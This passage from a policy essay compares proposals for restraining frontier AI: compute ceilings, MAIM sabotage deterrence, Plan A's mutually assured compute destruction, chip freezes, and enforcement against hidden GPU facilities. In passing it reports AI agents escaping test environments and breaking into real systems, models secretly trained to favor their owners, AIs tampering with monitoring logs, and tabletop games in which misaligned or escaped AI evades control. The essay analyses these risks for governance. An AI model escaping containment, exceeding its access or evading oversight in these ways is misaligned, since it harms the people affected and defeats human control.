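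Four leading companies had the same kind of accident in one year, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. If each company had an independent 20% chance of such an accident that year, the chance of all four having one would be 0.16% (0.2^4). At 80% each, it would be 41%. So either these accidents were likely at every company, or something the companies had in common raised the risk for all of them.

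The incidents plausibly have several common causes. All four companies had models that were good enough at hacking to get into real systems, and they probably trained them similarly, by rewarding them for completing tasks. But OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment, while Anthropic's setup was already connected to the internet. Reporting may also partly explain the timing of the news, because OpenAI's disclosure gave other companies a reason to search their own records, and a company that did not search would have had nothing to disclose.

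Adding developers would mean more accidents, whether or not their failures share a cause. If each of twelve developers has an 80% chance of an incident in a year, an average of 9.6 will have one. A shared cause would tend to make the accidents happen in the same period, perhaps just after models acquired a new skill, when nobody yet knew how to test it safely.

The cause matters more for prevention. If all developers share the problem, one solution, such as a standard way to isolate tests or a change in training, could protect them all, and newcomers could adopt it from the start. If each company makes its own mistakes, inspectors would have to check every developer separately, which gets harder as the number grows. Anthropic's account suggests some of both, because the models' recklessness may be common across developers, while the faulty setup was a local error.

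These accidents were small compared with the disasters people fear, and the companies had a chance to learn from them. Such learning depends on companies noticing and reporting accidents. A developer with a small staff that had just reached the ceiling might do neither, and a government running a secret program would be even less likely to tell its rivals.

### Whether a ceiling limits the harm

A supporter of a ceiling can reply that it limits how much harm any one actor can do, however many actors there are. This would be a good answer if the most capable permitted system were tolerable in anyone's hands, because the number of developers would then hardly matter for misuse.

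If the permitted system is too dangerous for some people to have, the ceiling limits only how much harm each of them can do. Suppose n people have access, a fraction r of them would do harm, and each of those does an amount d, so that the total harm is n × r × d. A ceiling might reduce d to a tenth of what it would have been. But if convergence also led someone to publish the weights, and access spread from 12,000 employees to ten million users, n would be about 830 times as large. Total harm would then be about 83 times as great, even if r stayed the same. This calculation doesn't matter for a weapon that could kill billions with a single use, because one attacker would be enough.

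A limit on training compute also doesn't keep d constant, because methods improve and people can make an existing model more dangerous without a large training run. ARTEX did this by giving ordinary language models the software to carry out an attack. A ceiling that is tolerable when a regulator sets it could therefore be too high two years later.

Defenses can improve too, so a system that is intolerable now could become tolerable later. If software companies fix most of the old flaws and their customers install the fixes, a model that can break into thousands of organizations today may later be able to break into very few. The same might happen in biology after years of work on vaccines and detection. A ceiling that delays more dangerous systems is more useful if people use the delay to build defenses like these.

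A ceiling at the late-2026 frontier would be hard to defend on this test. Models at that level have already broken into real companies when nobody wanted them to. The NCSC's view suggests that organizations with good security could cope with most attacks from somewhat weaker models, but it is not evidence about what the best models would do if anyone could use them. No existing study rules out serious biological misuse by a person with some training.

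Because training compute is an unreliable guide to what a model can do, regulators would have to test the best permitted models as a criminal might use them, with the safeguards removed and the best available tools attached. They would have to repeat the tests as methods improved. Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing would meet part of this need, and the company accepts that testing would have to be global, including in China, to be effective. If a permitted model failed, the regulator could lower the ceiling for future training but could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

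## Proposals that rely on mutual vulnerability, and proposals for a low ceiling

No government has tried any of the main plans for restraining AI rivals, so their supporters test them with arguments, written scenarios and games in which people play presidents and company heads. Such tests can expose a contradiction or a missing step, but they can't show whether real governments would sign a deal or keep to it. Some plans would make each country able to wreck the other's AI projects. Others would stop development early enough that a small violation should not be dangerous.

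### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025. They argue that a country trying to build superintelligence could use it to dominate its rivals, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Both possibilities give its rivals good reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

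Each country spies on its rivals' largest AI projects and watches their data centers, so that it can act if a project seems close to a decisive lead. It can begin with quiet sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that isn't enough, it can hack the data center's power or cooling, or as a last resort bomb it. A government that expects this has much less reason to race ahead, because it would probably lose the data center and might start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already roughly in this position. To keep the situation stable, they want governments to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see more of what goes on inside them.

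The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. But nuclear weapons deter by punishing an attacker afterwards, while MAIM deters mainly by making the attempt fail. Suppose that a successful breakout is worth G, that a sabotaged one costs L, and that sabotage works with probability s. The attempt doesn't pay if

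(1 − s) × G < s × L

which means that s must be greater than G/(G + L). If G is four times L, sabotage has to work more than 80% of the time, and if G is nineteen times L, more than 95%. The country that might cheat also has to believe this. That is difficult with cyberattacks, because a country that demonstrates one shows its rival which weakness to fix. Bombing is more certain to work, but a government may doubt that anyone would risk a war over a training run.

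A compute ceiling could give rivals a shared idea of what counts as a provocation, but it would be less useful against a breakout that relies on better methods and stays under the ceiling.

*Superintelligence Strategy* pairs MAIM, its proposal for deterrence between superpowers, with nonproliferation toward everyone else, especially terrorists, whom the threat of sabotage would not deter. MAIM is therefore not an argument for having many developers. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons, protect model weights from theft, and require safeguards against misuse. If a dozen countries could each sabotage the others' projects, the most easily alarmed country would decide when to attack.

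### The deal in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* (July 2026) makes this kind of vulnerability part of a treaty. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of about 2030. The forecasters recommend the scenario's policies and present their effects as a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they think people can't prevent superintelligence forever but can delay it until the world is ready.

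Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate about 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them to data centers that both sides can inspect. They then set a limit on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as good as the best human experts, and use millions or billions of copies to research how to make more powerful AI safe. They go further only when they are very confident in the answer.

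The plan is not strictly a compute ceiling, because it lets compute (C in E = A × C) grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while governments restrain the methods (A) that companies may use. But it is designed to produce convergence, with dozens of companies catching up and working just below the same limit.

Lagging companies catch up because research becomes public. Companies have to publish how they design and train their models, and logs of activity in their research data centers appear online in real time. Customers' conversations and the finished weights stay private. The plan also bans new open-weight models above a certain capability level. Many companies would therefore be near the ceiling, but anyone else could use the best models only through monitored data centers.

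### Why its authors want many developers

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, explains the reasoning in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If AI is allowed to speed up its own development, a company that starts six months early could end up far ahead of everyone else. If governments prevent this, a six-month lead is too small for a takeover, and several companies of similar strength can check each other.

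Having many companies also helps expose a secret breakout. A company might disguise the training of a stronger model as safety research, and a government inspector who visited once a month could easily miss it. Rival companies have the expertise to recognize the disguise and a commercial reason to report it. They could also read the logs at any time, so the cheater wouldn't have a month between inspections to work unobserved.

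The argument about power starts from the assumption that AI will eventually run most of the economy and the armed forces, so whoever controls the AI will control nearly everything. If only one company or government has the best AI, nobody else can resist it. With several equally good systems, customers could also switch if a company had secretly trained its model to favor its owner or a president. Kokotajlo accepts that having several developers is not enough by itself, because a dozen chief executives and a few presidents could still band together. This is another reason the proposal calls for research to be public.

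All this only weakly supports convergence under a plain compute ceiling. Kokotajlo expects slower progress and published research to let other companies catch up, and the publication is what would let them police each other. If companies kept their usual secrets, each additional developer would be another place to hide a violation and would have little ability to detect violations by others.

Kokotajlo thinks publication is also probably the part of the plan least likely to happen. A staff member at METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, writes in *total research transparency would be nice* that publication would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and much of the United States' lead over China. The staff member expects a more limited system of outside auditors. Plan A estimates a 5 to 20% chance that something like the plan will happen. If it does,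 Kokotajlo still puts the risk of total catastrophe at around 15%.

### Making data centers easy to destroy

The obvious danger of Plan A is that if the agreement collapsed after several years, countries would start racing again with far more chips than before. To address this, Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which the United States and China can each destroy the data centers that the other has built since the deal began.

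The proposal combines two methods. Chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. The new American data centers could also be built in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia, and the new Chinese ones in a country within America's reach, such as Canada. Seizing a data center abroad would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at one near Washington. Afterwards, each country would have roughly the computing power it had before the deal.

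Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the extra chips to flammable material piled up around a fire. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If compute grows by a factor of K, the explosion speeds up by a factor of

5^(log₁₀ K), or about K^0.7

The hundredfold growth by 2033 would make an explosion 25 times as fast, and the ten-thousandfold growth by 2040 would make it 625 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. In Gan's model, the response window also shrinks as chips accumulate, but by months over two years.

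Unused methods would also accumulate. Companies could publish ideas that governments considered too dangerous to use, and a cheater could put all of them into practice at once. Over time, more companies and countries would have enough chips and knowledge to start an explosion, so the large number of developers makes Plan A more dangerous in this respect.

#### Whether anyone would notice in time

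Critics point out that nuclear deterrence has an unusually clear warning signal. Radar can detect missiles in the air, and each side knows that the other can see them. For AI, the warning might come from a panel of experts who disagree about whether a new training method is dangerous, and a government that took several days to decide could act too late.

Kokotajlo answers that public logs would let rivals see a suspicious experiment almost at once. The logs would help rivals notice the experiment, but not agree on what it means. Kokotajlo's biggest worry about the plan is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. The logs would also be of little use if a cheater had tampered with the equipment that produced them, and Forethought notes that the cheater could have millions of expert-level AIs looking for a way to do so.

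#### Whether anyone would press the button

Even a government that was sure of a violation might not respond. Forethought observes that fear of retaliation, which keeps nuclear powers from attacking, would also keep a government from enforcing Plan A, because if it destroyed a cheater's data centers, it would lose its own.

Suppose that a country thinks a rival's breakout has a probability q of ending in a disaster that would cost it H, and that losing its own data centers would cost it D. It will destroy the rival's data centers only if

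q × H > D

If D is a tenth of H, a 10% risk of disaster is enough. If the economy comes to depend on AI so heavily that D is half of H, the country will put up with any risk below 50%. The threat therefore gets weaker as the plan makes people richer. D would also include more than data centers. Forethought argues that countries would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, which by then might be most of the physical economy, because otherwise the cheater could quickly rebuild.

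Kokotajlo accepts much of this and says the cost should be high, so that nobody threatens destruction over a trade dispute. Other countries might allow a breakout if they thought it would probably turn out fine. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be safer than the present race, because people would have had years to prepare. But a country with D at half of H would tolerate a 40% risk of disaster.

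Forethought suggests that AI systems could carry out the destruction automatically when they detected a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but people could no longer stop the destruction after a false alarm.

#### When one side depends more on chips

The plan assumes that the two countries are equally vulnerable, which might not be true. One critic imagines that China's economy depends less on AI chips than America's does. China could then gain by triggering the destruction on purpose, and American officials who foresaw this would refuse to sign. An unstable leader in either country might also use the button for reasons unrelated to AI.

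In Forethought's 2040 scenario, by contrast, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. The United States has 80% of the older chips that would survive and China has 8%, so the destruction would cut China's compute from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it. China might then be the one afraid to respond. Which country had more to lose would depend on how much of each economy ran on AI by then, and each could suspect that the other had less to lose.

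The paper's general defense is that destruction has to hurt whoever starts it. This doesn't help a country that expects to be hurt more than its rival.

The problem gets worse with a third power. If Europe reached the frontier, some of its data centers might be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. Neither country could then stop Europe alone, and the United States would have to trust China to do its share. China and Europe could also attempt a breakout together.

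### Disputes and private bargains

Plan A explains in detail how countries would watch each other, but not how they would settle a disagreement about what they saw. Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese company working on AI that learns on the job, a capability that might make existing safety methods useless. If China's regulator allowed the work and the United States objected, the two countries would argue and might threaten tariffs or other penalties. In the scenario, the outcome depends on what most nations think, weighted by their bargaining power.

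Critics reply that an international agreement is supposed to replace this kind of contest. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute procedure so that members do not have to fight a trade war over each disagreement. Two governments about to give each other the power to cripple their economies would want to know what process would come before anyone used it. Any rule might also favor one side. If only two countries vote, they can deadlock, and if others join, the United States and China may both refuse to accept being outvoted.

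One author replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. The author also argued that public research and mutual vulnerability would be an improvement on today even if countries had to handle each dispute ad hoc. That may be true once the deal exists, but the lack of a set procedure is also a reason governments might never sign it.

Another criticism is that a small change could turn any plan to share power into one in which the governments in charge keep it for themselves. For example, they could keep the inspections but drop the privacy protections, and the people left out would have no way to stop them. The paper's reply is that there are degrees of concentration, and that a group of governments, some of them democratic, would be much less bad than a single dictator.

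Something similar happened in one of the project's games. The players had aligned the AI, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader. Having dozens of companies might not prevent this, because every company is subject to a government and only two governments would have to agree. Giving more countries control over the off switch would make such a bargain harder, but it would also make it more likely that one of them used the switch by mistake.

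Many critics also objected to the surveillance. If nearly all serious work goes through AI and governments can inspect every large data center, they might be able to read almost everything. Alexander rejects the charge in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, saying the rules are meant to let both countries know where the chips are. But governments could use the same inspections for other purposes, and open-weight models that people run themselves are one of the few protections against that. One of the plan's authors thinks it would still work reasonably well without the ban on such models. The author admits that terrorists would then probably engineer pandemics eventually, but hopes better defenses would prevent the worst.

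### Freezing the chips instead

Forethought would instead start by banning new data centers and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through better methods. In the formula E = A × C, total compute (C) would stay fixed while efficiency (A) rose. This is close to a compute ceiling, except that the ban would limit how many chips exist as well as the size of each training run.

If such a deal broke down, countries would need time to build new data centers before they could race at full speed. Freezing the number of chips would also be easier to reverse than building 10,000 times as many, because countries could later decide to build more but would find it very hard to destroy those they had already built.

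Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative but sees three problems. First, nobody can uninvent a method. Second, new methods are more likely than larger models to break existing safety techniques. Third, extra chips let a country use the safest kind of AI even if it needs ten times as much compute.

Better methods would also leak to hidden projects, which would find it harder to get more chips. Forethought suggests favoring methods that work only at a large scale, or only on the chips that legal projects use. Even so, it only leans toward freezing chips and is unsure which approach is safer. No experiment has compared the two approaches.

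### A ceiling far below the frontier

Plan S is the AI Futures Project's name for shutting down frontier development. The version that Eli Lifland, another author, finds most attractive would have countries halt progress for at least three to five years and then proceed much more slowly than in Plan A. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty is stricter, with a ceiling below existing models and limits on research.

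A low ceiling would probably have more developers near it than a high one, because more of them can afford a training run that size. But their models would at first be no better than those people can already download, so convergence would add little danger. If convergence is harmful mainly because it spreads new capabilities, lowering the ceiling removes most of the harm without having to reduce the number of developers. Existing models stronger than the ceiling allows would remain a problem.

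Supporters also like the simplicity of the rule. Under Plan A, regulators would have to judge repeatedly whether a new system was safe, under pressure from companies to approve it. Under Plan S, the answer is no until there is a very strong consensus to continue. Supporters point to human cloning, which countries have largely avoided, as evidence that such a norm can hold. The comparison isn't very close, though, because human cloning was never worth trillions of dollars.

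The restrictions on research follow from the same caution. A government can switch off a data center, but once someone publishes a much more efficient method, anyone can use it. Some supporters think the next big advance could come from a small group working with modest computers. If so, controlling large data centers would not be enough, and publishing all research, as Plan A requires, would make things worse. Defenders of Plan A reply that most advances in methods mainly help those with a lot of compute.

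Lifland objects to Plan S mainly because it has to last. He puts the risk that an international deal will dissolve or become badly impaired at 35 to 40% within five years. If the risk stayed constant, it would be about 60% over ten years. If the deal failed after three years, Plan A would at least have produced three years of safety research by better AI systems, while Plan S would have gained little besides time. Plan S would also make a hidden project more valuable, because even a slow one would eventually overtake legal projects that were standing still. Under Plan A, governments could let legal projects move just fast enough to stay ahead.

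The choice therefore depends on whether working with more capable AI teaches people to control it faster than it exposes them to the risk of losing control. Kokotajlo would move toward Plan S if he were convinced that countries could keep a deal for decades. He reports that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect Plan A to fail earlier, when officials approve systems that only seem aligned.

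### When a hidden facility becomes enough

Any ceiling has to be enforced against people who hide their chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, define a policy's enforcement breaking point as the amount of compute below which the policy stops working. As AI methods improve, smaller facilities become dangerous and more people can afford to cheat.

A review of eight proposals found that they focus mostly on monitoring chips that inspectors already know about. This can work for facilities of any size, because inspectors can cut the power if they have to. Tracking new chips also looks feasible, since one company makes the essential lithography machines and three make the fast memory. The weak point is finding chips that someone has already hidden.

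The table combines their descriptions with the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100. The last column assumes the chips run at 40% of their rated speed for a year.

| H100 chips | Approximate cost | Power | What an observer could see | Operations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $310 million | 10 MW | Cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of that size | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 1 MW | Coolers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 1.3 × 10^25 |
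| 100 | $3 million | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with no distinctive signs | 1.3 × 10^24 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could still find most facilities with 10,000 chips but would do much worse with smaller ones. They base this number on a single study of satellite images, in which a computer program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide anything. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

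A container of 100 chips could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP within a year. Two other proposals set their limits at 10^27, which the same container would need almost 800 years to reach. A low ceiling is therefore much easier to break in secret, but breaking it is also less likely to be dangerous. Safety depends on how soon a facility too small to find could train a dangerous system.

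Suppose that inspectors can find any facility larger than 10,000 H100s, which limits a hidden one to 1.3 × 10^26 operations a year. The next table shows how long it would take before a hidden facility could build a dangerous system if methods become three times as efficient each year, as in the estimate used so far, or only 50% more efficient each year because of restrictions on research.

| Compute a dangerous system needs at the start | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises 50% a year |
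|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 1.9 years | 5.1 years |
| 10^28 | 4.0 years | 10.8 years |
| 10^29 | 6.1 years | 16.5 years |

Making a dangerous system need ten times as much compute delays it by about two years if efficiency triples each year, and by almost six if efficiency rises by half a year. That difference is why supporters of a low ceiling also want limits on research. Nobody knows which row is right, or whether a ban on research would slow progress that much.

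Plan A relies less on finding every chip, because its legal projects keep making progress. Alexander reports that a project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The K^0.7 rule gives a similar estimate of about 19 years with 1.5% of the chips, if the explosion would take one year with all of them.

That estimate may be too optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten cite public data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. They think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million (5% of the total) unaccounted for. A project that somehow gathered all of those would need about eight years by the same rule. Both figures also leave out the improved methods that Plan A would publish for anyone to use. Governments could probably trace more chips than outside researchers, since they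 can demand sales records, so tracing 98.5% may be possible.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Developers near the ceiling | What rivals can see | Response to breakout | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Few, mostly in the superpowers | What spies find and governments choose to show | Sabotage, then attacks on data centers | No agreed point at which to attack |
| Plan A | Dozens of companies in several countries | Nearly all chips and all frontier research | Diplomatic pressure, then destruction of new data centers | Chips accumulate, and governments may not dare to destroy them |
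| Forethought's freeze on chips | As many as the existing chips allow | Nearly all chips, if inspections work | Time to react while the cheater builds new data centers | Better methods leak and nobody can take them back |
| Plan S with a low ceiling | Potentially very many, with older capabilities | Known chips and some research | Inspectors shut down the facility if they find it | The deal has to last, and a hidden project gains more by cheating |

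The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop games, which are the closest thing to a test of these designs. Most began a few months before AI could automate AI research, and typically ended with superintelligent systems that could easily have taken over if misaligned. About ten began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average.

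In roughly two of those ten games, the players limited how much compute companies could use for AI development, regardless of what they used it for. Because the rule was so crude, they made it very strict, and few researchers could work with capable systems. After several years, the researchers had made little progress on safety. A new American administration then lifted the limits, the race resumed, and misaligned AI took over. A simple compute ceiling could plausibly fail this way, which supports Lifland's worry about spending the time badly.

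The games are weak evidence of how likely any of this is. The people who wrote the plan organized the games, and whoever plays the AI decides whether it is misaligned. The Plan A games also start with the deal in place, so they don't test whether governments would agree to one. Still, some outcomes were unplanned. In three or four games, countries had shut down most data centers and begun to rebuild slowly under international control, while the United States or China ran a small secret project and an escaped AI moved between people's laptops to avoid the police. In each of these games, time ran out before the players could find out who would win.
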